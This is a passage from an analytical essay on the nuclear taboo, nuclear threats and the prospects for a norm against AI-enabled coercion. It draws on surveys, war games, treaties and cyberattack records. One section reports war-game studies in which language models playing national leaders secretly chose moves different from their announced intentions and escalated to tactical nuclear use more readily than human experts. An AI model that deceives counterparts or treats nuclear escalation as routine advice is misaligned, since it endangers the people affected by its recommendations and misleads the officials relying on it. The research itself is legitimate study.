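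Schwartz's result is a problem for Paul's theory as well as Tannenwald's. Paul expects a state to hold back because others would think badly of it, but many people in friendly countries apparently would not. None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the scenarios are a good match for a strong state facing a much weaker one.

Russians were more reluctant in surveys by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco. Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 64 percent opposed even a demonstration nuclear explosion, and 71 percent opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine. The two researchers also repeated a pre-war experiment with a representative sample to see whether years of official nuclear threats had changed people's minds. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports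 that approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly. The researchers suggest that Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more worried about retaliation, and that these effects cancelled out.

Russians disapproved about equally of nuclear use in a conflict over Crimea and in one with NATO in the Baltic states. If direct retaliation were their only concern, they would probably have objected less in the Crimean case, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. But they may have expected a strike there to bring NATO into the war.

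### Whether officials are more restrained

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. Public attitudes affect the decision only if the president shares them or worries about them, so it matters whether people close to power think differently from the public.

Reid Pauly's 2018 article, *Would US Leaders Push the Button?*, uses the declassified records of 26 Cold War war games in which teams of American policymakers decided how their government should respond to an imaginary crisis. Pauly found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, including against opponents that had none. The records are valuable because the players were the kind of people who would have advised a president in a real crisis, and they had to work out a policy together instead of answering a survey. But they played in front of colleagues, so anyone who wanted to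 use nuclear weapons had a professional reason to be careful about saying so.

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and on a group of American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* also reports substantial gaps between British members of parliament and citizens.

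Logan's explanation is that most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Members of the public who knew more, or who considered the subject important, answered more like the officers. If knowledge produces the restraint, teaching people about the weapons might spread it. But presidents aren't elected for their knowledge of nuclear weapons, and those who take office knowing little more than their voters might lack that restraint.

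Officials also pay attention to the public. *Atomic responsiveness* (2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on American and British government employees. The researchers told some participants that public support for a nuclear strike was higher and others that it was lower, then asked for their own views. The three scenarios were an Iranian chemical attack, a North Korean nuclear attack and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). When told that public support was higher, participants were more willing to support a strike and thought the country's leader was more likely to order one. Public opinion had less effect on their own support when the strike would be retaliation for a nuclear attack.

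Officials' greater restraint is therefore only a partial safeguard. In peacetime most voters are not thinking about nuclear weapons, and officials can follow their own judgement. After an attack that killed thousands of soldiers, public support for a nuclear strike would probably rise, as it did in the Iran surveys, while officials were deciding what to do.

### Language models as national leaders

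Defence ministries are exploring AI for analysing intelligence and planning for crises, so future leaders may get some of their advice from language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

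In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move had changed.

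In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes short of an attack on the enemy's homeland. The figure may overstate how often the models fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counted every move at or above that level, and some of the higher options were threats, such as a "final nuclear warning". Even so, the models mostly discussed nuclear use as one more instrument, and Payne found no expressions of horror at it. They did treat the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as significant, but they showed the most restraint much higher up the scale, at all-out nuclear war, which occurred three times. In two of these cases, the accident rule raised an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to that level. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

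Players never chose any of the eight options for making concessions in the 21 games. Opponents reduced their aggression after only about a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. In games with no set end, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17 percent of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of them. It still tried to limit the damage, for example by aiming at military targets and not cities. Payne suspects that its training to be helpful and harmless made it reluctant to escalate without ruling it out, but he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

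Officials who tested an AI adviser on slow-moving crises might find it cautious, and then get very different advice in an emergency. Payne also summarises a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

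Payne's games are much weaker evidence about the taboo. A game with winners and losers encourages players to try to win, and people playing board games also do things they would never do in government. Some of the instructions also encouraged this. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable. No people played the same 21 games, so nobody knows how much less often they would have used nuclear weapons. The models are also no longer the newest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since broadened this kind of testing to include arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

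Payne offers two explanations for his results. The models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. We can't tell from the games which is right, but under either explanation they suggest a risk in taking advice from such a system. A model that routinely listed a small nuclear strike among the options, with its pros and cons, would make it harder for officials to treat nuclear use as out of the question, as many did during the Vietnam War.

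### Attitudes to coercion with AI

No published survey appears to have asked people whether their government should use AI to coerce a rival. The nearest surveys are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries in late 2020, about six in ten people opposed using them. But in survey experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were much more willing to use such weapons when this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. The effect of protecting American forces closely resembles the results of the Iran surveys.

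*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a war game that comes closer to the kind of coercion advanced AI could make possible. Its 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear states. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command, and others learned that their own command was vulnerable to one. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons, though some were tempted to automate the decision to launch or hand it to lower-ranking commanders. The greater danger came from teams whose overconfidence in their cyber weapon encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Their behaviour gives little sign of a norm against disabling a rival's deterrent, although the researchers were not looking for one.

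The experiments suggest that ordinary citizens are averse to using nuclear weapons but will often accept their use for a large enough military advantage. Officials seem more firmly opposed, but nobody knows what it would take to change their minds, because a war game cannot reproduce the prospect of a real defeat. These findings are compatible with the historical record, since surveys present a nuclear strike as a reasonable option from the start, whereas the norm seems to have been most effective in Washington when it kept the option from coming up. We therefore can't conclude from the Iran surveys that the taboo never restrained anyone, or from Vietnam that it would hold if a president asked for a list of targets.

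A norm against AI coercion would probably start with less public support than the nuclear taboo. In experiments, people were less willing to use nuclear weapons when the victims were described vividly or when there was a risk of retaliation. Using AI to black out a rival's capital for an hour might leave few visible victims, and a state with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to fear retaliation.

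## Nuclear threats and the present condition of the taboo

The nuclear taboo permits threats, so it would be an incomplete model for preventing AI coercion even if people came to find such coercion as repugnant as nuclear use. A government does not break the taboo by warning its neighbour, "Invade us and we will destroy your capital." A norm against AI coercion would have to stop a leading state from saying, "Sign this treaty or we will shut down your power grid."

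Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. But governments rarely respond to a threat as they would to an attack, and the nuclear powers have based their defence policies on threats for decades. They might give up these threats more readily if threats seldom gained them anything, but political scientists disagree about how often threats succeed.

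### Whether nuclear threats extract concessions

Most of the research is about *compellent* threats, which a state makes to get another state to do something, such as withdraw its troops or hand over a province, rather than to deter it from acting.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, collected more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others, even when the analysis accounted for the possibility that nuclear states pick different disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest, because a strike would ruin a disputed province rather than capture it, and that using them to punish would bring the attacker worldwide condemnation. They later expanded the argument into a book. In a roundtable on the book,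 Tannenwald called some of its findings "stunning", including that nuclear states are less successful at coercion than states without nuclear weapons (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-15*).

The same issue of the journal carried an apparently opposite result. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest of nerve, in which each side lets the danger of nuclear war rise until one gives in. The state that would suffer less in such a war can tolerate more danger, so its opponent should give in first.

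Kroenig's sample is small. His 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, according to South Asian Voices, and pairs from the same crisis are not independent of one another. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, the strategist Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case that nuclear superiority matters little when both sides can destroy each other.

The two studies also measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones and asked whether a state got what it demanded. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other and asked whether they achieved their goals, which can include keeping what they already have. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a state keep what it has without helping it get what it demands. Kroenig acknowledged on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that the variables differ, though he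 also accused his rivals of "less than careful social science research".

Success rates can be misleading because they don't account for how much each state demands. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. If a refused demand brings nothing, the strong states gain 45 percent on average and the weak states gain 15 percent.

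Nuclear states make coercive threats far more often than other states. According to Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, nuclear states attempt compellence about once in every 1,000 opportunities and succeed about once in 5,000, while non-nuclear states attempt it about once in 16,000 and succeed about once in 69,000. Threats by nuclear states therefore succeed about 20 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for non-nuclear states, which fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding. But nuclear states win concessions nearly 14 times as often per opportunity because they make many more threats. They may do so for reasons other than their nuclear weapons, since most also have large conventional forces and interests in many regions.

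Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected which states end up in a crisis. A state that sees a confrontation coming can back away if it expects to lose. The pairs that remain are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. A large advantage should help when a threat is a surprise, because the target has no chance to back away beforehand. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

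AI coercion might succeed where nuclear threats have failed. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear threats work poorly partly because carrying them out would do too much harm to the state that made them, but blacking out a rival's city for an hour could do the leading state very little harm. The rival might also not know what the leader's systems could do until it received the demand. So even if nuclear threats have a poor record, AI threats might work, and a state that renounced them might be giving up something more valuable than nuclear threats.

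### Attempts to forbid threats

The arms control analyst Michael Krepon proposed extending the norm against nuclear use to cover threats. In *Stigmatizing Nuclear Threats*, he wrote that the United States had threatened nuclear use far more often than any other country, and twice as often as the Soviet Union between 1970 and 1990. In his view, these threats had not changed the outcome of any crisis in which the target also had nuclear weapons. He thought they were even less useful against countries without nuclear weapons, because carrying one out would permanently disgrace the attacker.

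Krepon proposed that people condemn every nuclear threat, whoever makes it, as a threat to commit a crime against humanity. He expected leaders to keep making threats as long as they believed threats were useful, and hoped only to make the practice rare. The main difficulty with his plan is defining a threat. He counted veiled remarks, as well as raising the alert level of nuclear forces or moving them to a tense area. A bomber flight might be a threat, an exercise or a precaution, whereas everyone would know if a nuclear weapon had exploded over a city.

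Governments have sometimes adopted similar language. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies declared at their Bali summit in November 2022 that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Russia, which had been making such threats all year, joined the consensus. The G20 repeated the sentence in New Delhi in 2023. The sentence does not identify an offender or define a threat. The six G20 members with nuclear weapons kept their deterrence policies.

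Some promises to non-nuclear states are more precise. A protocol to the 1967 treaty on Latin America commits the five recognised nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to use or threaten force against Ukraine's territory, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Any state with a lead in AI that offers its rivals a similar assurance will have to explain why it would be more reliable.

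The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, contains the clearest ban. Its members may not possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), a repost of a UN News story. At their first review conference, in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but did not agree on how to fund it in the long term.

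The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). This position follows from the treaty's ban on threats, because a state cannot renounce nuclear threats and still rely on nuclear deterrence. The nuclear powers stay out for the same reason. The treaty shows that diplomats can write a ban on threats and get many countries to accept it, but so far only countries without nuclear weapons have joined.

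A ban on spoken threats would also fail to prevent some coercion. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann quote Henry Kissinger's warning that "overt threats have become unnecessary", because everyone would have to take Soviet nuclear weapons into account anyway. A state known to have powerful AI might also get concessions without mentioning the AI.

### Russian threats over Ukraine

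When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never experienced. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September he promised to use every means available to defend Russian territory and added that he was not bluffing. In November 2024 he approved a revised nuclear doctrine that broadened the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

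The threats have continued. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. Medvedev has little direct power and often talks this way, according to Sanders (2026) in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. Writing for Russian state media, Rutkovskaya (2026) reports in *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* that Medvedev also argued that Russia's doctrine in effect allows a preventive nuclear strike when an attack threatens the state's existence or does it unacceptable damage. He was referring to massed non-nuclear air and missile attacks that could cause industrial, environmental or social disasters.

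These threats have not made Ukraine surrender. Western governments gave it tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, often after months of hesitation, but did not send their armies to fight. The threats appear to have failed to compel Ukraine but at least partly deterred NATO, though Western leaders would have had good reason to avoid a direct war with Russia even if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons.

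Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine are hard to classify. Russia tells NATO to stay out, which sounds like deterrence, but it does so to protect an invasion. A norm that forbade coercive threats and allowed deterrent ones would have to deal with threats that are both.

### Fewer limits and smaller weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, notes that neither country now has any legally binding limit on its nuclear forces. The UN General Assembly's president told the ban treaty conference that this was the first time since 1972 that the two countries had been without such limits. He added that the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without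 agreement.

New START limited how many weapons each side deployed but did not forbid their use, so its end does not directly weaken the taboo. But the treaty's end removes one of the settings in which, Tannenwald argues, governments had to defend their nuclear policies to others. Woolf suggests that nuclear states could begin to repair the damage by repeating their past statements about the dangers of nuclear war.

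On 19 November 2026, Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, where they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. Unlike the G20 in 2022, the three presidents did not condemn nuclear threats. Four days later, Russian media published Medvedev's argument for preventive strikes.

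*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear forces and will recommend more options for limited nuclear war. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of defence policy, wants "rationally employable, limited options" that would not start an uncontrollable escalation. He worries that political leaders might refuse to order the larger attacks in existing plans. The additional options probably mean more types of small, short-range weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed authorising new air-launched and ground-launched ones.

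Colby treats a leader's likely refusal as a weakness in the plans, whereas anyone who values the taboo would welcome it. The Eisenhower administration promoted small weapons for a similar reason, but Colby has not called nuclear weapons ordinary, and he says that official policy on when the United States would use them will not change. Still, neither he nor the head of Strategic Command made clear whether the new weapons would be for first use, which is what the taboo concerns, or for responding to a nuclear attack.

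Critics expect the plan to make nuclear use more likely. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" in a 24 November letter to the defence secretary. The analyst Joe Cirincione warned that the review blurs the line between nuclear and conventional forces. *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (nuclear-news, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI models escalate to global war 95 percent of the time. This piece of his evidence is weak, because he seems to mean Payne's games, most of which stopped short of all-out nuclear war.

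### Whether the threats weaken the taboo

Frequent talk of nuclear strikes may weaken the taboo, because officials who discuss them every few months make them easier to consider. When a threat goes unpunished, other governments also learn that they can make one with few consequences. If small nuclear weapons then make a threat easier to carry out, a leader who has repeated it for years may feel obliged to act on it.

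The same record can also count in the taboo's favour. Russia has suffered heavy losses and serious setbacks in a long war against a country without nuclear weapons, and it has still not used its own. Its threats frighten people largely because they regard nuclear use as unlike anything else in war. Medvedev also seemed to feel that nuclear use needed justification, and a government that saw the bomb as an ordinary weapon would not need to defend its use in a law journal. According to *Медведев обосновал возможное применение ядерного оружия международным правом* (Belkin, 2026), he cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion and took it to mean that a state may use nuclear weapons to save itself, although the court had said it could not decide whether such use would be lawful.

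Russian restraint also has practical explanations, including the weapons' limited battlefield value, American warnings and the risk of losing China's support. Smetana and Onderco found that Russian approval of nuclear use had not risen significantly, which is some evidence that the taboo has not eroded. The prohibition on first use therefore still seems to be holding in late 2026, but with less support around it. The much weaker norm against threats has hardly restrained Russia.

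### Automated threats

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out could bring retaliation and would break the taboo. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, fear that a government could overcome both problems by handing the decision to a machine.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry about an aggressor that invades a neighbour and then announces that its missiles will launch automatically if anyone comes to help. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It was built to guarantee retaliation. If it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer.

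One study tested how British members of parliament and the British public would respond to an automated nuclear threat. In its scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they intervened. Participants found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

In reality, the target would have to believe that the government had given up control, and a government could claim this while secretly keeping a way to cancel the launch. Survey participants also risk nothing whether they stand firm or give way. Even so, the experiment suggests a way around the taboo without changing anyone's moral beliefs. The taboo works by making people unwilling to give an order, so it has less effect once no further order is needed. AI coercion could involve the same kind of commitment, with a system that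 attacks a rival's networks unless the rival meets a deadline.

### What would follow a first use

Scholars of norms generally think a norm can survive a single violation. Its survival depends more on whether other states treat the act as a violation and punish the offender. It is hard to say how those states should respond if the violation is a nuclear strike.

According to the logic of deterrence, the victim or its allies might reply with a nuclear strike of their own, so that nobody concludes that nuclear aggression works. This might well restore deterrence, but it would also confirm that nuclear weapons are useful for national defence, which is the belief the taboo exists to suppress. On this argument, states could save the taboo only by other means, such as isolating the attacker diplomatically, cutting off its trade and defeating its forces with conventional weapons.

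Answering a nuclear strike with another would make nuclear weapons less exceptional than if everybody punished the first strike by other means. Some participants disagreed at a 2019 workshop that an American defence agency held on how to respond to a North Korean nuclear attack. They suggested that nuclear reprisal might preserve the taboo. They have a point, since the taboo forbids first use and a reply would not strictly break it. Schelling's example of poison gas also shows that a threat to reply in kind can uphold a limit, but that threat worked because nobody had to carry it out.

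A weak conventional response to a nuclear attack might let the attacker keep what it had won, and other governments would see that, but a response strong enough to threaten the attacker's survival could provoke a second nuclear strike. American officials faced this problem in the autumn of 2022, when they warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine but did not say publicly what those would be.

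States that wanted to uphold a norm against AI coercion would face a similar choice. If they answered one blackout with another, they might deter the offender, but they would also be treating attacks on a country's power supply as a normal way to settle disputes.

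## Which uses of AI would be forbidden, and whether a violation could be seen

States can punish a violation only if they agree that one has happened. A nuclear explosion is hard to dispute. It happens in an instant, people for miles around see it, and instruments in other countries detect the shock and the radiation. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so there are few suspects.

AI coercion could lack all of these features. The model that finds a flaw in a power station's software may be the one engineers use to repair it. A blackout can come from an attack, a storm or a bad software update. A government could build up its hold on a neighbour over several years, through loans, propaganda and control of computing services. AI might help at every stage, but the neighbour would not clearly lose its freedom on any single day.

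### The record with other technologies

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, places advanced AI among *non-kinetic* technologies, which work mainly through information rather than physical force. A bystander cannot see them in use, and they do military harm only once somebody connects them to hardware such as a pipeline or a fighter jet. She finds that governments have controlled such technologies weakly, whereas treaties cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. UN experts have made recommendations about cyber operations, but no treaty stops them. Automation has no international controls, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. She argues that this is because leaders feel less urgency when the harm is intangible and the technology has many other uses.

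The pattern has exceptions. States allocate radio frequencies by treaty, although these are non-kinetic, and Dumbacher lists only a political declaration for autonomous weapons, which she counts as kinetic. Visible suffering may explain the difference better than physical force does, since poison gas and fallout made people ill in ways anyone could understand. If so, the record is discouraging for a norm against covert influence, but less so for a norm against using AI to shut off a city's water.

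Verification is also a dominant theme in the 43 works on AI and nuclear history that Hatz reviewed. Several abandon the idea of a broad ban on military AI and look for specific capabilities that states would be willing to limit and able to check. Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles to argue that inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. Baker thinks AI agreements could become about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focus on computer chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also warn that such controls may do little once someone has released a trained model.

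By counting a state's chips, a rival could learn roughly how much AI the state could run, but not what it was using the AI for. Chip counts would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a limit on owning AI than for enforcing a norm against coercing people with it.

Hatz finds that nuclear history provides warnings about what will fail. One warning is that a bright line around AI is difficult to draw. The history also provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

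### What international law already forbids

Some of what a leading state might do with AI is already illegal. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, though many governments treat a cyberattack as force only if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. A blackout that killed hospital patients might qualify, but one that only cut the lights for an hour probably would not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* therefore overstates the ban's reach when it says the ban is already a norm against disruptive or destructive cyber activity.

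The rule of *non-intervention* covers milder acts. It forbids states from coercing one another on matters each has the right to decide for itself. In the leading case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 against the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and for mining the country's ports.

Under the Court's test, the pressure must concern something a state may decide freely, such as its political system, economy or foreign policy, and the method must be coercive. American support for the contras met both conditions. It was enough that the United States meant to coerce the Nicaraguan government, so the judges did not need to decide whether it also wanted to overthrow that government.

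The Court did not, however, consider the United States' economic pressure on Nicaragua a breach of the non-intervention rule. The United States had ended its aid, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, in 1985, imposed a trade embargo. The Court did find that the embargo undermined a treaty of friendship between the two countries.

By this test, a state that cut off power to a rival's province to make the rival sign a treaty would break existing law, with or without AI. An embargo planned by AI probably would not break it. But the judges gave no reasons on this point and referred only to the measures Nicaragua had complained of, so a future court could decide that a much harsher embargo was coercive. Influence that nobody notices is harder to fit into the test.

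The judgment also explains how a rule can survive frequent breaches. States had often backed rebels abroad, but the Court treated the rule as intact because they had not claimed a legal right to do so. It quoted its own warning from 1949 that a right to intervene "would be reserved for the most powerful States", which would include a state that led in AI.

Enforcement is the weak point. The United States stayed away from the main hearings and rejected the judgment. The Court also held that if an intervention falls short of an armed attack, the victim may take proportionate countermeasures, but other states may not use force on its behalf. If a leading AI power coerced a small country without an armed attack, the coercion might be illegal, but the country's stronger allies could not lawfully respond with force.

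### How the norm on critical infrastructure has held

The closest existing norm to one against AI coercion is in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior online. One is that a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls these negotiations the most influential multilateral ones on the subject.

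The norms are voluntary, and UNIDIR's *Insights into Cyberthreats and International Security in 2025* (2026) classes them as commitments rather than legal obligations. The norm on infrastructure also applies only to activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can decide that the norm permits it. The experts also didn't define critical infrastructure, which leaves the category without a bright line. They invited each state to share its own view of what counts, and the United States includes film studios as well as power stations. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, North Korea's attack on Sony was therefore probably an attack on critical infrastructure.

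States have breached the norm repeatedly. In December 2015, six months after the experts finished, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. At the end of December 2025, an attack hit about 30 Polish renewable energy sites, a manufacturer and a plant supplying heat and power to nearly 500,000 customers, according to VOI's *Poland accuses Russian intelligence of orchestrating cyber attack in late December* (2026). Polish defenders stopped it before it did widespread harm.

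The following July, a British power plant went offline for four days after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). In August, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) described a years-long campaign against American power companies and the Department of Energy. Some campaigns of this kind may not break the norm, because it forbids damage and disruption, and an intruder can stay inside a power company's network for years without causing either.

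Such attacks are common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and Holyrood (2026) reports that about three-quarters were thought to involve hostile states. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) found disruptive elements in over 69 percent of the operations it attributed to Russian actors, up from 55 percent.

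Western governments may have acted against the norm too. According to Briefly's *Energy infrastructure cyberattacks are suddenly in fashion* (2026), a cyberattack on Venezuela's power grid was part of the American operation that seized President Maduro in January 2026. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites Venezuela, Ukraine and Iran as evidence that cyber operations are becoming an important part of warfare.

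Negotiators have done little to strengthen the norm. A UN working group finished in July 2025 with a report that contained little that was new, according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026). *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* adds that the European Union and several developing countries wanted the group to prioritize AI threats, but the United States and Israel opposed addressing them in detail.

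So the norm has not kept civilian services safe, although none of these attacks left a large population without power for long. It may have had a weaker effect, since governments accused of such attacks usually deny them rather than claim a right to carry them out. By the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, a rule can survive breaches that nobody defends as lawful. But a government that only wanted to avoid sanctions would also deny its attacks.

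### Identifying the attacker

Investigators took a long time to settle on who had attacked Poland's power grid. On 30 January 2026, a month after the attack, Polish authorities pointed to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. Early attributions also named units of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. Britain and the European Union did not formally blame the FSB until July, when they imposed joint sanctions, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. A government facing an ultimatum might have only hours to decide who was behind a blackout.

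States can also act through proxies. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) lists criminals, self-proclaimed activists and private companies alongside Russia's intelligence services. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on Russian-backed volunteers who target utilities in 20 NATO countries. Investigators may identify a volunteer who opens the valves at a water plant but still be unable to show who chose the target.

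Ordinary accidents also make attacks harder to identify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 serious power cuts a year and a foreign attack causes one of them. Its investigators flag 90 percent of attacks as attacks, but they also flag 10 percent of accidents. In an average year they would flag 0.9 attacks and 1.9 accidents, so about a third of their accusations would be right. Investigators of a nuclear explosion don't have this problem, because nuclear explosions don't happen naturally.

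A rule specifically about AI would also require proof that the attacker had used AI. Such proof is sometimes available. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware called LameHug that used a language model to write its commands once it was inside a network. But if a model in a government laboratory had found a software flaw months earlier, and a person had then written the attack that exploited it, the victim's engineers would probably see no trace of the model.

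Forbidding the harm, whatever tool caused it, would be more practical. *AI In Cyber* comes close to this when it concludes that existing agreements can cover AI as long as they focus on behaviour and intent. But a norm that did not name AI would, unlike the nuclear taboo, not be about a single frightening technology, and campaigners might find it harder to build a stigma.

### Four possible rules

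A norm against AI coercion could take at least four forms:

- A survival rule would forbid any use of AI that threatens another state's existence, the outcome that Patell and Guest call trampling.
- A deterrent rule would forbid AI-enabled attacks on a state's nuclear command or on the forces it would retaliate with.
- A services rule would forbid AI-enabled attacks on essential civilian services, such as electricity and water.
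- An ultimatum rule would forbid a state to back its demands with AI.

Five invented cases show how these rules differ. In each of them, one state leads in AI and has a nuclear-armed rival.

- Blackout: the leader uses AI to cut off power to one of the rival's provinces for an hour, then demands that the rival sign a treaty.
- Submarine hunt: the leader's AI combines data from ocean sensors to follow every one of the rival's missile submarines. The leader attacks nothing and demands nothing.
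- Sanctions: AI works out which 40 imported parts the rival's factories can least do without. The leader stops selling them until the rival frees some political prisoners.
- Influence campaign: thousands of invented people, all run by AI, spend two years persuading the rival's voters to elect a party that favours the leader. Nobody finds out.
- Warning: the rival invades a small neighbour, which asks the leader for help. The leader threatens to use AI to disable the railways that supply the invading army unless it withdraws.

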